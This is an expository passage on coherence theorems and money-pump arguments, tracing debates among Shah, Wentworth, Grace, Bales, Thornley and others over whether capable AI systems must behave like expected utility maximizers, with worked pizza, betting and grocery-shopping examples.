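If one prize were worth less than an apple, the decision would depend on the weight given to each side of the coin. The theorem of the alternative can provide such weights if we treat "a dollar if heads" and "a dollar if tails" as different goods, like apples and oranges. A bet is then a trade between them, and their prices, scaled to add up to 1, have the form of probabilities, much as in Nau and McCardle's theorem.

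Yudkowsky gets his rules for probabilities from Dutch books instead. In one example, which we can apply to a storm and a power cut, an agent gives the storm a 60% chance and gives a power cut a 70% chance if there is a storm. The chance of both should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, but the agent puts it at 20%. It will therefore accept these bets, shown with its gain or loss in each case:

| Bet | No storm | Storm, no power cut | Storm and power cut |
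|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $0.60 to get $1 if there is a storm | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Pay $0.70 to get $1 if there is a power cut, with a refund if there is no storm | $0.00 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| Take $0.20 and pay $1 if both happen | +$0.20 | +$0.20 | −$0.80 |
| Total | −$0.40 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The agent loses money in every case, but the example assumes that it already judges a bet by multiplying each payoff by a probability. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his arguments for the rules of probability assume this too. For a proof that an agent must multiply by such weights at all, he refers readers to Wald's theorem, which he says he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. He uses the Allais example to give a sense of the reasoning, but an agent that sticks to its plan can avoid the loss in that example. Weights inferred from bets in dollars also reflect more than beliefs, as in the case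 of the farmer's drought ticket.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect real machines to be perfectly coherent, since checking every possibility would usually take too much computation. But he argues that if a powerful AI wasted resources only in ways people couldn't detect, it would look coherent to them, and they could reasonably describe it as an expected utility maximizer. To predict what it would do, they would still have to infer its utility function from its behavior. Critics soon objected that every behavior fits some utility function.

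## What a resource must be like to measure preference, 2018 to 2022

Rohin Shah gave this objection a general form in 2018. An agent's policy specifies what it would do after every possible history of the universe. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 each time the agent does what its policy prescribes and 0 each time it does anything else. The agent earns 1 at every step and no other behavior earns more, so it maximizes this function. This construction works for any behavior, so we cannot predict anything about what an agent will do from knowing only that it maximizes some utility function.

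The construction needs a small repair, which a commenter pointed out. Suppose a machine's policy is to switch itself off at once, and to beep at every step if for some reason it's still running. Over ten steps, switching off earns 1 unit, while ignoring the policy once and then beeping earns 9. The machine's actual behavior is then not the best by its own supposed utility function. The problem goes away if one departure from the policy also forfeits all later utility. (Shah had assumed an agent that runs forever, for which either version works.)

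On this view, even the buyer who trades pizza slices in a circle maximizes something. Perhaps the buyer prefers histories that include every topping. Philosophers call this move fine individuation. It treats a mushroom slice at noon and a mushroom slice at 12:05, after three trades, as different outcomes, so the buyer never returned to an earlier one. One proposed remedy is to ask people whether they had such distinctions in mind, but we can't ask a machine that doesn't exist yet.

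Shah's own examples include a robot that only twitches because a random number generator controls its motors. The robot maximizes a utility function by the construction above, and nobody can exploit it, but it won't gather resources or resist shutdown. It could even contain an accurate model of the world, as long as the model didn't affect the motors. Shah also suggests imagining a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. An argument for AI risk should still work there, but most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms wouldn't apply, leaving little more than the requirement that the AI rank outcomes consistently. Shah finds it hard to believe that a danger to humanity follows from that requirement.

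He thinks people will probably build machines with goals. But that would be a fact about people and their methods, and it doesn't follow from the theorems.

Letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time might restore some content, since going around in a circle then can't be valuable in itself. Shah sees no reason to assume in advance that an AI's preferences have this form, and this restriction leaves out things people care about, such as whether somebody kept a promise. If the state is described in enough detail, utility can also still depend on history, since the buyer's receipts are part of the present state.

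### Reading preferences from spending

In his review of Yudkowsky's essay, John Wentworth agreed that every system technically maximizes something, but argued that coherence theorems don't let an observer pick any utility function that fits. The observer first chooses a resource, then infers the agent's preferences about everything else from how it uses that resource. If the agent could have reached the same outcome with less of the resource in every possible case, it has wasted some, and it does not maximize utility over those outcomes.

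In a 2022 essay he applied this to a person who pays $3 to go from anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom and back to anchovy. Either this person has no utility function over toppings, or they don't prefer more money when the topping is the same. A utility function over histories still fits their behavior, but the claim was about toppings. Once we specify the outcomes and the resource, the claim that an agent is a maximizer can turn out to be wrong.

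A reader asked why Wentworth needed a resource at all, since anyone can spot a circle of choices without one. Another replied that a circle with no loss isn't obviously a problem. Someone who changes pizza toppings every week for variety also ends up back at anchovy, and nobody would call that a mistake.

Wentworth named two properties that make money usable as a measure of preference. Amounts add up across decisions, so that two payments of $1 make $2. More money is also better, all else equal. He called money a "measuring stick of utility" because lengths along a ruler also add up, and bigger numbers mean more distance. The agent need not want the resource for its own sake. Robert, the hospital administrator, wants money only for the lives it can save.

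Wentworth expected the theorems to apply to living cells, which have to use energy efficiently. He wanted a sense in which a bacterium searching for food approximates a maximizer and a rock doesn't. Looking for losses alone won't provide one, because a rock never spends anything and so has no losing cycles, just like the agent that refuses every trade. The bacterium does spend energy, and its spending could be inconsistent.

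Shah accepted that the claim has content once there is a resource, but only if the agent has no preferences about how the resource is used. If the pizza buyer loses a cent to a friend who runs the shop, and likes the friend to have money, the cent is a gift. Shah thought that even giving someone unlimited dollars could make sense if the giver expected the recipient to do more good with them.

Shah complained that some presentations of the argument assume a resource without defending the assumption, which had misled readers, himself included, into thinking that AI risk follows from simple mathematics. He was about 98% confident that no specific coherence theorem would change his objection. But he agreed that for a particular system, such as a bacterium, the scarce resource is often obvious. Wentworth added that the objection weakens when we know what a system would do in other circumstances.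 Shah agreed, but nobody has that knowledge about a future AI described only as intelligent. By the end they differed mainly in emphasis, and Wentworth worried that Shah's readers had come to think coherence arguments rarely apply to real systems.

### Five requirements

Wentworth's two properties are not enough to give every outcome a definite price that stays put. For that, a resource has to be:

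- Monotone: more of it is always better, all else equal.
- Additive: the amounts that separate decisions use up add to a total.
- Divisible: the agent can pay in amounts small enough to match small differences in value.
- Tradeable: the agent can exchange it for any of the changes whose value is in question.
- Independent in value: a unit is worth the same whatever the outcome, however much the agent has left, and whatever the state of the world.

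Water stops being monotone when the tank is full. Losing a liter then leaves the agent no worse off, so a series of trades that ends a liter short isn't wasteful. One of Wentworth's commenters proposed that it's enough if more is never worse, but that condition is too weak, since a full tank meets it. Another noted that the resource must be under the agent's own control, since money in an enemy's hands does harm. For an agent that only wants to be richer than a rival, paying the rival $1 is twice as bad as burning $1, because the payment changes the difference between them by $2. Wentworth lists momentum as a resource alongside energy. Momentum adds up, but it has a direction, and a spacecraft about to dock usually needs less of it.

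Time isn't always additive. Laundry and a roast that each take an hour can be done in the same hour. A commenter observed that a person who understands engineering and fundraising can achieve a great deal before owning anything. But a person can use knowledge, like a screwdriver, without using it up, so we can't measure their preferences by how much they have left.

To see why divisibility matters, suppose an agent with circular preferences would pay up to $3 for each of the three swaps in a round, but it has only $10 tokens and traders don't give change. The agent never pays for anything, so an observer never discovers that its preferences are circular. If the agent had cents, a trader could take $9 from it per round.

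On tradeability, suppose a laboratory can spend its grant only on equipment and can't sell its staff's hours. Its purchases may show how many centrifuges a microscope is worth to it, and its schedule may show how many lectures an experiment is worth. But nothing it does sets an exchange rate between microscopes and lectures, and it wastes nothing by lacking one.

Scoring an option by adding up points for its features works only if the features matter independently of one another. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes somebody choosing a flat who awards points for a good location, a short commute and being able to get up later, which counts the same advantage several times. Size, location and cost are better candidates for adding up, even if location and cost tend to go together in the market. Money and outcomes often aren't independent in this way, because how much a dollar matters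 can depend on which outcome the agent has.

### Prices that change with wealth

Suppose an agent values its situation at its wealth times v, where v is 1 if it has outcome A and 1.1 if it has outcome B. With $100 and A, its situation is worth 100. It will pay p dollars for B as long as

(100 − p) × 1.1 ≥ 100,

which means up to about $9.09. With $50, the same calculation gives about $4.55.

No trader can money-pump this agent, because every trade it accepts leaves wealth times v at least as high as before, and returning to A with less money would lower it. The same reasoning applies to any agent that values its situation more when it has more money, however that value depends on the outcome. But this agent has no single price for the move from A to B, so no one can predict what it will pay from numbers attached to A and B alone.

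The changing price can also look like a bid-ask gap, although the agent buys and sells at the same price on an actual round trip. With $100 and A, the agent pays up to $9.09 for B. If it pays that much, it has $90.91 left and will accept exactly $9.09 to return to A. With $100 and B, it demands $10 to switch to A, because its situation is worth 110. An observer who compared the $9.09 with the $10 might wrongly conclude that the agent was passing up gains of as much as 91 cents.

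The agent can still lose money by trading if an outside event changes its wealth. Suppose it pays $9.09 to swap A for B, and then a storm does $40.91 of damage, leaving it with $50. It will now accept $5 to swap back, and end up with A and $55. If it had refused both trades, it would have had A and $59.09. The trader has made $4.09, much as with the candle shopper. Gustafsson wouldn't count this as a proper money pump, because the agent didn't know the storm was coming. If it had known, it would have paid at most $5.37 for B.

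This agent always pays one eleventh of its wealth for B, so if we measure money by the logarithm of wealth, B has a fixed advantage of log 1.1. Rescaling money this way doesn't work for some other agents. Let A be worth the agent's wealth, as before, and let B, which might be a boat with upkeep, be worth 1.2 times its wealth minus 10. At $100 the agent will pay up to $8.33 for the boat, at $50 it is indifferent, and at $40 it demands $1.67 to take it. No single ranking of A and B describes this agent. Yet nobody can money-pump it, and it maximizes a utility function over outcome and wealth together.

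Dollars add up for both agents, and both always want more of them, so Wentworth's two properties hold. But the agents don't meet the condition from Smith and Foley's work on thermodynamics, which requires utility to equal money plus some function of everything else.

Limiting the argument to small bets, as Nau and McCardle do, avoids part of this difficulty. If B were only 0.01% better than A, our first agent would pay about a cent for it at $100, and the payment would hardly affect what it paid next. But other changes in wealth would still affect the price. If some event left the agent with $50, it would pay only half a cent.

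### Money that is worth more in some states

Bruno de Finetti relied on small stakes too. People may care less about each extra dollar as they get richer, but he argued that this doesn't matter in practice when the bets used to measure someone's probabilities are small. He called this the hypothesis of rigidity. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that it isn't sufficient, and added the condition that the person's fortune, apart from the bets, must be independent of the events being bet on.

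*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) compares three ways of asking an expert for a probability. In a lottery method, the expert gives the known chance of winning a prize that they would like as much as winning the same prize if the event happens. A scoring rule penalizes inaccurate forecasts, and a promissory note pays out if the event occurs. "Other stakes" in the table means that the event affects the expert's fortune apart from the payoffs.

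| The expert | Lottery | Scoring rule or promissory note |
|---|---|---|
| Values every dollar equally | Gives the true probability | Gives the true probability |
| Doesn't, but has no other stakes | Gives the true probability | Gives it only in the limit, as payoffs approach zero |
| Doesn't, and has other stakes | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

The farmer who paid 33 cents for a drought ticket belongs in the bottom row. Suppose the farmer thinks the chance of a drought is 20%, will have $50,000 after a drought and $100,000 otherwise, and values wealth by its logarithm, so a dollar matters twice as much after a drought. A neighbor thinks the chance is one third and will have the same wealth either way. The neighbor will also pay 33 cents, so we can't distinguish the two by any small bet on the drought.

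In the notation of Nau and McCardle, the weight that a person's small bets reveal for a state s is proportional to

p(s) × u′(w(s)),

where p(s) is the person's probability for the state, w(s) is their wealth in it, and u′ is the extra utility of one more dollar at that wealth. Bets reveal only the product. This is enough to predict the farmer's next small bet, but not what happens if the farmer takes out crop insurance that makes wealth the same in both states. The farmer's price would then fall to 20 cents, while the neighbor's stayed at 33.

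A market can hide beliefs even more thoroughly. Suppose two people each have $100 whether or not there is a drought, and both value wealth by its logarithm. One thinks the chance of a drought is 20% and the other thinks it's 50%. If they can trade freely, the price of a ticket that pays $1 in a drought settles at 35 cents. The first person ends up with about $57 in a drought and $123 otherwise, and the second with about $143 and $77. At those holdings, each will buy or sell a little more at 35 cents, so their prices match even though their beliefs haven't changed.

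Nau and McCardle report that Kadane and Winkler called this kind of agreement "startling and unreasonable," but don't see it as a problem themselves. They think we can safely claim to know an agent's numbers only in a market that has settled, and that what we know there is the product. That position is reasonable for predicting trades, but less comforting to somebody who wants to know what a machine believes or wants.

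The probability inferred from an agent's bets can also depend on the currency. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, examine how the units used to settle losses affect the ranking of decisions. Suppose an agent gives some event a 50% chance and judges bets by their average value in dollars. A euro will be worth $2 if the event happens and $1 if it doesn't. A ticket that pays €1 if the event happens is worth $1 on average, and a euro for sure is worth $1.50, so the agent will pay up to two thirds of a euro for the ticket. An observer who inferred the agent's probability from its bets would get 50% if the bets were in dollars and 67% if they were in euros.

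Suppose one decision loses 5 units of currency if the event happens, and another loses 6 if it doesn't. If the units are dollars, the average losses are $2.50 and $3, so the first decision is better. If they are euros, the average losses are worth $5 and $3, so the second is better. We can't tell from the agent's bets which currency keeps its value, because an agent that gave the event a two-thirds chance and valued a euro equally in both states would make all the same bets.

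### Where the resource comes from

Wentworth acknowledged that the theorems assume resources exist, and asked how we would find them in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics, where nothing is labeled as money or energy. He listed other problems, including that an idealized market can waste nothing without being equivalent to a single maximizer.

His best guess was that an agent makes many decisions that are only loosely connected, and that a resource is the small amount of information that connects them. Suppose a household makes ten decisions with four options each, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. If the decisions affect one another only through a shared budget, whoever makes the last one only needs to know how much money the other nine left. This also explains why more of a resource is better, since a household with $60 left can do anything it could have done with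 $50.

Not every such summary is a resource. Two cooks who share an oven may affect each other only through its temperature, which is a single number. But a hotter oven isn't always better, and one cook doesn't leave fewer degrees for the other. So we need a further condition to pick out things that behave like a budget. The later *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assigns values to a final state instead, because any policy is optimal if we can choose the rewards at earlier steps freely.

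In the meantime, Wentworth relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals need similar means, such as energy and money. He argued that the systems we care about are those that steer part of the world into a small set of states, and that a system that throws away energy or money won't be very good at that. He called this argument intuitive rather than mathematical.

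The argument that an agent that wastes no resources must behave like a maximizer can easily become circular. Formal work on instrumental convergence tends to start with agents that already maximize a utility or reward function. If that work is our reason to think a machine wants energy, we can't use the machine's energy spending to prove that it must be a maximizer. We also can't present a desire for resources as a result of the coherence theorem, which matters for arguments about power-seeking.

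The argument is no longer circular if we have a separate reason to think that the agent wants more of the resource. Wanting more is a much weaker property than maximizing. Alice wanted more apples and more oranges, and still traded them at inconsistent rates. We could offer a bacterium free extra sugar to see whether it takes it, and then check whether it exchanges resources at consistent rates. It might pass the first test and fail the second. For a machine that nobody has built, we have to forecast that it will have goals that energy helps it reach. That may be a good forecast, but it's the kind of extra assumption Shah was asking for.

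Instrumental convergence also falls short of the five requirements. A delivery robot that needs exactly 10 kilowatt-hours for its trip loses nothing by wasting 2 if it has 12, or all 7 if it has 7. Uncertainty helps somewhat, because more energy is then always better. If headwinds are possible, the robot's chance of arriving might be 90% if it starts with 10 kilowatt-hours, 99% with 12, and 99.5% with 14. But the first 2 extra kilowatt-hours are worth eighteen times as much as the next 2.

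Similarly, a dollar left over in Robert's budget is worth something to him only if he can spend it later. If the hospital has to return unspent money in December, two plans that save the same number of lives are equally good to him, even if one costs $900,000 more.

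## Whether waste creates pressure towards coherence, 2021 to 2023

Somebody with circular preferences about pizza loses nothing if nobody offers the three swaps. A coherence argument shows that this person could lose money, but not that they will, or that losing it would change their preferences. To predict how a machine will behave, we also need to know how often its inconsistencies would make it lose resources, and whether those losses would lead anyone to correct the inconsistencies.

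In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), AI researcher Katja Grace replied to Rohin Shah's objection that every behavior maximizes some utility function. She accepted the logic but thought that probabilities matter more, because coherence can make some behaviors more likely even if it rules none out.

Her example is Assistant-Bot, which arranges a gym membership for its owner. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evenings only, when a better deal was available for $5. If the bot really wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep money, but weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, it is giving away money it would rather keep. That is a reason for it to change, even if an observer could explain its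 behavior by saying that it likes this exact sequence of events.

Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off.

She guesses that an agent that becomes more coherent will mostly keep its existing aims. If it is unsure whether a red ball is worth 10 blue balls or 15, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will then waste less and pursue its aims more effectively, so it will usually look more goal-directed.

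An agent's owner can also have a reason to reform it. An agent can consistently value red balls more on Tuesdays. But if the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the agent then buys one for $15 because it's Tuesday, the two of them together have spent $2 more than they needed to.

### What the agent must already care about

Shah replied that this reasoning works if the agent already cares about something reasonably simple. He had been arguing against the claim that rationality requires a superintelligent machine to care about things. He questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Grace then distinguished an agent that at least sometimes has some drive toward something from one that pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence gives an agent with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones, but can't give goals to an agent that has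 none. Neither knew how strong this pressure is.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer. Grace had appealed to preferences inside the agent, but in a footnote she identified those preferences by the behavior they tend to produce, which brings back Shah's problem. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a video game. We could prove theorems about health points, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver to maximize them would probably make a bad liver. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a proof that good triage requires something like health points would be a big step forward. Ngo agreed that such a proof could help with triage, but not with designing artificial livers.

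We can measure how much money an agent loses without answering Ngo, but we need an answer to predict whether the agent will change to avoid the loss, because that depends on its internal workings.

### Whether the loss matters to the agent

Grace also doubted that an inconsistent agent must see the loss as a loss. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is willing to sell an apple for $1 and buy it back for $2, so by its own standards it is no worse off with a dollar less. By repeating the trades, it can reach the same conclusion about losing $100. If it also values a loaf of bread at $2, then the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples, so its valuation of bread is inconsistent too. Such an agent could decide that losing money is fine, because the loss is equivalent to a series of trades it finds acceptable.

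One reply to Grace was that someone with slightly inconsistent preferences who pays to swap pizzas in a circle will soon compare what they have with what they had three swaps ago. They will see that they have the same pizza and less money, and stop.

But agents can stop losing money without making their preferences consistent. One commenter pointed out that an agent might adopt a simple fix for a particular money pump. The pizza buyer could refuse any swap that would return them to an earlier slice with less money than before. This would end the losses, but the buyer would still have circular preferences and no utility function over toppings. So pressure to avoid losses doesn't always push an agent to become a maximizer.

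Grace's summary for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists what must be true for the possibility of loss to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect inconsistency in its preferences and change them. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make this a priority. And the agent must respond by becoming more consistent, instead of concluding that losing money is good. Grace thinks some pressure towards coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter.

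### When a repair is worth the cost

In a simple form, the benefit of repairing an inconsistency is

N × L − C,

where N is how many times the losing trades will occur while the agent is in use, L is the average loss each time, and C is the cost of finding and repairing the fault. C includes lasting costs, such as slower decisions.

Suppose a company buys office supplies using a program with circular preferences, which cost the company $3 about 20 times a year, or about $300 over five years. If an engineer would charge $400 to find and fix the problem, the company should leave it alone. But if a supplier notices the cycle and exploits it 20 times a day, the company loses $60 a day, and the repair pays for itself within a week.

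The repair is also worthwhile if no supplier notices but 1,000 companies use the same program. Without it, they will together lose $300,000 over five years, and a single $400 repair can fix every copy. People can't share repairs this way, so the same small inconsistency might survive in a person but not in widely used software.

### Traders, surroundings and selection

A trader can make N large by repeatedly making offers that exploit the fault, but only if the trader knows about the fault and is able to make those offers. Bales gives the example of an AI whose preferences about a rare mineral can be exploited only by somebody with access to the mineral.

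The trader may not need to know much, though. Lanier and colleagues consider prices and purchases that vary randomly but follow a stable pattern. A trader who knows only how often each price and each bundle of goods occurs can, in the long run, extract as much per period as one who foresees every purchase.

Losses can also occur without a trader. John Wentworth points out that the bacterium *E. coli* can't sign contracts or choose between arbitrary trades. Any energy it wastes probably escapes as heat, and another organism could capture that energy only by restructuring the bacterium's metabolism. This kind of loss happens whenever ordinary conditions trigger the fault, whether or not anybody knows about it. But as *Agency and Coherence* observes, an inconsistent agent in mindless surroundings falls into traps only as they happen to come up, so inconsistencies about rare situations can last.

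Selection among competing designs favours those that waste less, even if no agent notices or minds its losses. Suppose two kinds of bacteria are equally common, but one wastes energy and leaves 1% fewer descendants per generation. The wasteful kind's share falls from 50% to 27% after 100 generations, and to below 1% after 500. *One path to coherence* adds that an inconsistent agent may have several ways to become consistent and no reason to prefer one of them. Agents that become consistent in a way that preserves resources will tend to survive better or control more of the environment.

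Selection rewards overall performance, however, and being consistent can slow an agent down. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that never makes an inconsistent step with one that makes an inconsistent step 1% of the time but is 1% faster. In a task of up to 68 steps, the faster agent has a better than even chance of making no mistakes, and so of finishing first.

These sources of pressure also penalize different kinds of waste. A trader makes nothing from an agent that refuses every offer. Selection, however, penalizes missed gains as well as losing cycles, because a bacterium that spends energy to reach food will outcompete one that never does. An agent has definite prices only if it avoids both kinds of waste.

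### Bales on whether AI will avoid exploitation

Bales examined a version of the coherence argument with three premises:

- An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is open to a guaranteed loss.
- AI systems about as capable as people, or more so, will not be exploitable in this way.
- Knowing that these systems behave like expected utility maximizers helps us predict what they will do.

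He rejects all of them as stated. The claim about the axioms fails at the continuity axiom, as Omohundro's argument did. He suggests that we could either drop that axiom, which might make the model less informative, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

There is a reasonable case that capable AI won't be exploitable. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent and will discard the less competent ones, probably with help from AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should make systems less exploitable.

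But competition hasn't removed exploitable preferences from companies. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a board that decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards vote this way, so either the losses are small or voting has benefits that outweigh them. (A board that votes on each question once also has few chances to go around in a circle, which keeps N small.)

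Bales thinks consistent preferences protect an agent less than they seem to, because they don't protect it from fraud, threats, or losing trades to somebody who understands the stock market better. He accepts that an agent can lose out even when nobody is exploiting it, but thinks this justifies protection only against losses that are likely to arise naturally.

Consistency also has disadvantages. The effort of making a system consistent could go into something else, such as teaching it about finance. Maximizing expected utility takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent describes the world in fine detail. And an AI with circular preferences may prefer not to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, while the successor prefers A to C. The successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, which makes things worse by the original AI's preferences.

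Bales agrees with Shah that any behavior fits some utility function. To predict an AI's behavior, he argues, we need independent reasons to think it has a certain kind of utility function, perhaps from studying current training methods. He notes that we also need similar limits on the AI's probabilities, since odd enough beliefs could otherwise explain any behavior. Once we know this much about an AI's goals, that knowledge may be more useful than the theorem.

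He ends up making the weaker claim that avoiding exploitation will push advanced AI toward approximating an expected utility maximizer, most strongly in situations that the AI often encounters and where exploitation is a serious risk. This fits the formula above, because N × L is large in those situations.

### How much inconsistent shoppers could lose

Researchers have since run consistency tests on AI models, but data on grocery shoppers provide a benchmark measured in money. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, studied 494 households that shopped at four stores in a Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for violations of the generalized axiom of revealed preference, the condition in Afriat's theorem.

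The money pump index for each violation is the profit a trader could make by reordering the purchases, divided by what the household spent on those bundles. If the consumer paid $5 for each of two bundles that a trader could buy for $4 each, the index is 20%.

Of the 494 households, 396 violated the axiom at least once, but their average index was only about 6%, or $12.80 of the average monthly food bill of $213. Violations were also infrequent, averaging about 3 of a possible 325 pairs of periods among the households that had any.

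With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader 2026) used random sampling to estimate the average over cycles of every length and got almost the same result, 6.07%. Households' smallest violations averaged 3.4% and their largest 9.4%, although one household had a violation of 40%.

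Even these figures may overstate the inconsistency. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less with coupons. When they treated the coupon discounts as measurement error, none of the violations was large enough to rule out a consistent shopper. However, their test tends to miss real violations, and it assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a household. When they simulated households that divided the same budgets among foods at random, only three or four out of 494 violated the axiom, so passing this test is poor evidence that a household is maximizing anything.

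These figures give a rough estimate of N × L. A pair of periods covers about $426 of spending, and 6% of that is about $26. Three separate pairs would cost a household about $77 over two years, or 75 cents a week. A trader who also exploited purchases like the candle shopper's, which satisfy the axiom, could take more. Still, few people would plan their groceries much more carefully to save 75 cents a week, so with losses this small, the inconsistencies could persist indefinitely.

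By Lanier and colleagues' theorem, a shopper from whom no reordering could extract much is also close to maximizing some utility function.

Other research on people also suggests that the pressure is weak. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig) argues that there is little evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off, or that they fail to learn to avoid it when it does. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) likewise reports little evidence of measurable harm. Consistency may not be a general trait, since *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) found no correlation between how consistent people were in experiments and in the supermarket.

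The calculation could differ for a machine that makes the same mistakes for many people. If one program bought groceries for a million households and lost each of them $38 a year, a single repair would save $38 million a year.

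## Agents that waste nothing and still lack a single utility function, 2019 to 2023

Suppose two friends share a pizza and change it only if both agree. One likes pepperoni, the other likes mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. They will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both. But they won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, because the friend who would lose a topping vetoes it.

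John Wentworth used a committee like this in *Why Subagents?* (2019) to show that a system can avoid losing cycles without being a single maximizer. The friends never trade in a losing cycle, because every trade they accept leaves neither of them worse off. Yet no utility function over pizzas fits their choices. If pepperoni had higher utility than mushroom, they would trade mushroom for pepperoni, and if the two had equal utility, they would trade either one for the other plus a small bonus.

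The friends' preferences are incomplete, meaning that they leave some pair of options neither ranked nor equal. Wentworth argues that a committee that needs unanimous agreement can represent any such preferences, provided they contain no cycles. To see how, we can list the full rankings that agree with everything the friends do prefer. There are two, from worst to best:

- cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both
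- cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both

If we give each member of a committee one ranking, the committee approves exactly the trades that the friends approve. The committee may need more members when there are more options, but a finite number of members is enough if the number of options is finite.

### Who owns what

Wentworth's real-world example is a financial market. In a small version, Alice and Bob own all of a market's 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. Alice always keeps two thirds of her wealth in peppers and a third in mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse. If Alice owns almost everything, the peppers are worth about twice as much as the mushrooms, so a mushroom sells for about half a pepper. If Bob owns almost everything, a mushroom sells for about 2 peppers. An outsider who offers 1 pepper for a mushroom will find a seller in the first case but not in the second, although the market holds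 the same goods in both.

AI researcher Nate Soares works through a similar market in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). (His version mixes up how much of each good the two traders hold when prices settle, so the numbers here are different.)

Once Alice and Bob have made every trade that helps them both, an outsider can't get a mushroom out of their market for nothing, because one of them would be worse off and would refuse. But the market has no fixed exchange rate between peppers and mushrooms, and no utility function over its total holdings. Its choices also depend on how wealth is distributed inside it, which Wentworth calls hidden state.

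He handles other kinds of dependence on the past in the same way. Suppose a traveler prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveler can't move directly from one to the other, so we don't need to say which is better. If we split states this freely, we can explain any behavior, as Shah did with whole histories. The split is more informative for a market, because anyone with access to the accounts can check who owns what.

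Wentworth left out uncertainty, and called that part of the problem wide open. Statisticians and economists had already dealt with some of it. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), dropped completeness from the axioms that Anscombe and Aumann used to derive expected utility. The remaining axioms give a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes Aumann himself as finding completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint." These results describe an agent's preferences at one moment, though, and the argument about waste concerns a series of choices.

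### The egg, the album and the missing dollar

In Thornley's example, a collector can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change this. If the collector owns the egg, somebody could offer the album in exchange for it, and then offer the egg back for the album plus a dollar. Neither swap goes against the collector's preferences, so the collector might accept both and end up with the same egg, having wasted a dollar. The philosopher Ruth Chang described a similar series of offers in 1997.

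But the collector doesn't have to accept both swaps. Unlike a pizza buyer with circular preferences, who wants each swap, the collector merely doesn't mind them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes that such agents never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. By the second offer, the collector has turned down the egg. The egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg, so the collector keeps the album.

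Thornley argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its own preferences. Suppose an agent can take A, or go on to a second choice between B and C. If both B and C were worse than A, it would take A. Now suppose the agent goes on and B is worse than A, so the policy requires C. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have taken A. The same reasoning works for longer series of choices.

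The proof needs three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance what offers it will get.
- It can work backward from later choices to earlier ones.

The collector needs only a good memory to avoid the egg trade, since the policy works even if the second offer is a surprise. But the collector needs foresight to guarantee that the policy always permits at least one option. Suppose the collector gives up the egg because they expect to choose between the egg plus $1 and the egg minus $1. If the actual choice is between the egg minus $1 and the egg minus $2, the policy forbids both. Thornley replies that the mistake is in the collector's beliefs, and that someone with complete preferences would have made it too.

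A commenter on his essay points out that memory is also a resource. An agent that follows the policy has to remember what it has turned down, and it might gain more by using that memory for something else.

### Gustafsson's stronger version

Gustafsson tries to construct a series of offers that compels agents with incomplete preferences to accept a loss. He begins with the collector's second choice, between the album and the egg minus a dollar. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. Taking the egg minus a dollar is then permissible, because the collector doesn't prefer the album to it. Yet the two swaps together are irrational, and Gustafsson holds that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. So the first swap must be irrational, and the collector should have kept the egg. He then uses this requirement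 to build the series of offers.

Thornley says that using the argument to predict what machines will do requires a different assumption, that advanced machines will in fact ignore options they no longer have. A machine that follows his policy doesn't ignore them. Another commenter finds the requirement itself odd, because under it the collector must keep the egg if there is even a tiny chance of later choosing badly. Such a risk could break a tie between two things of equal value, but the egg and the album aren't tied.

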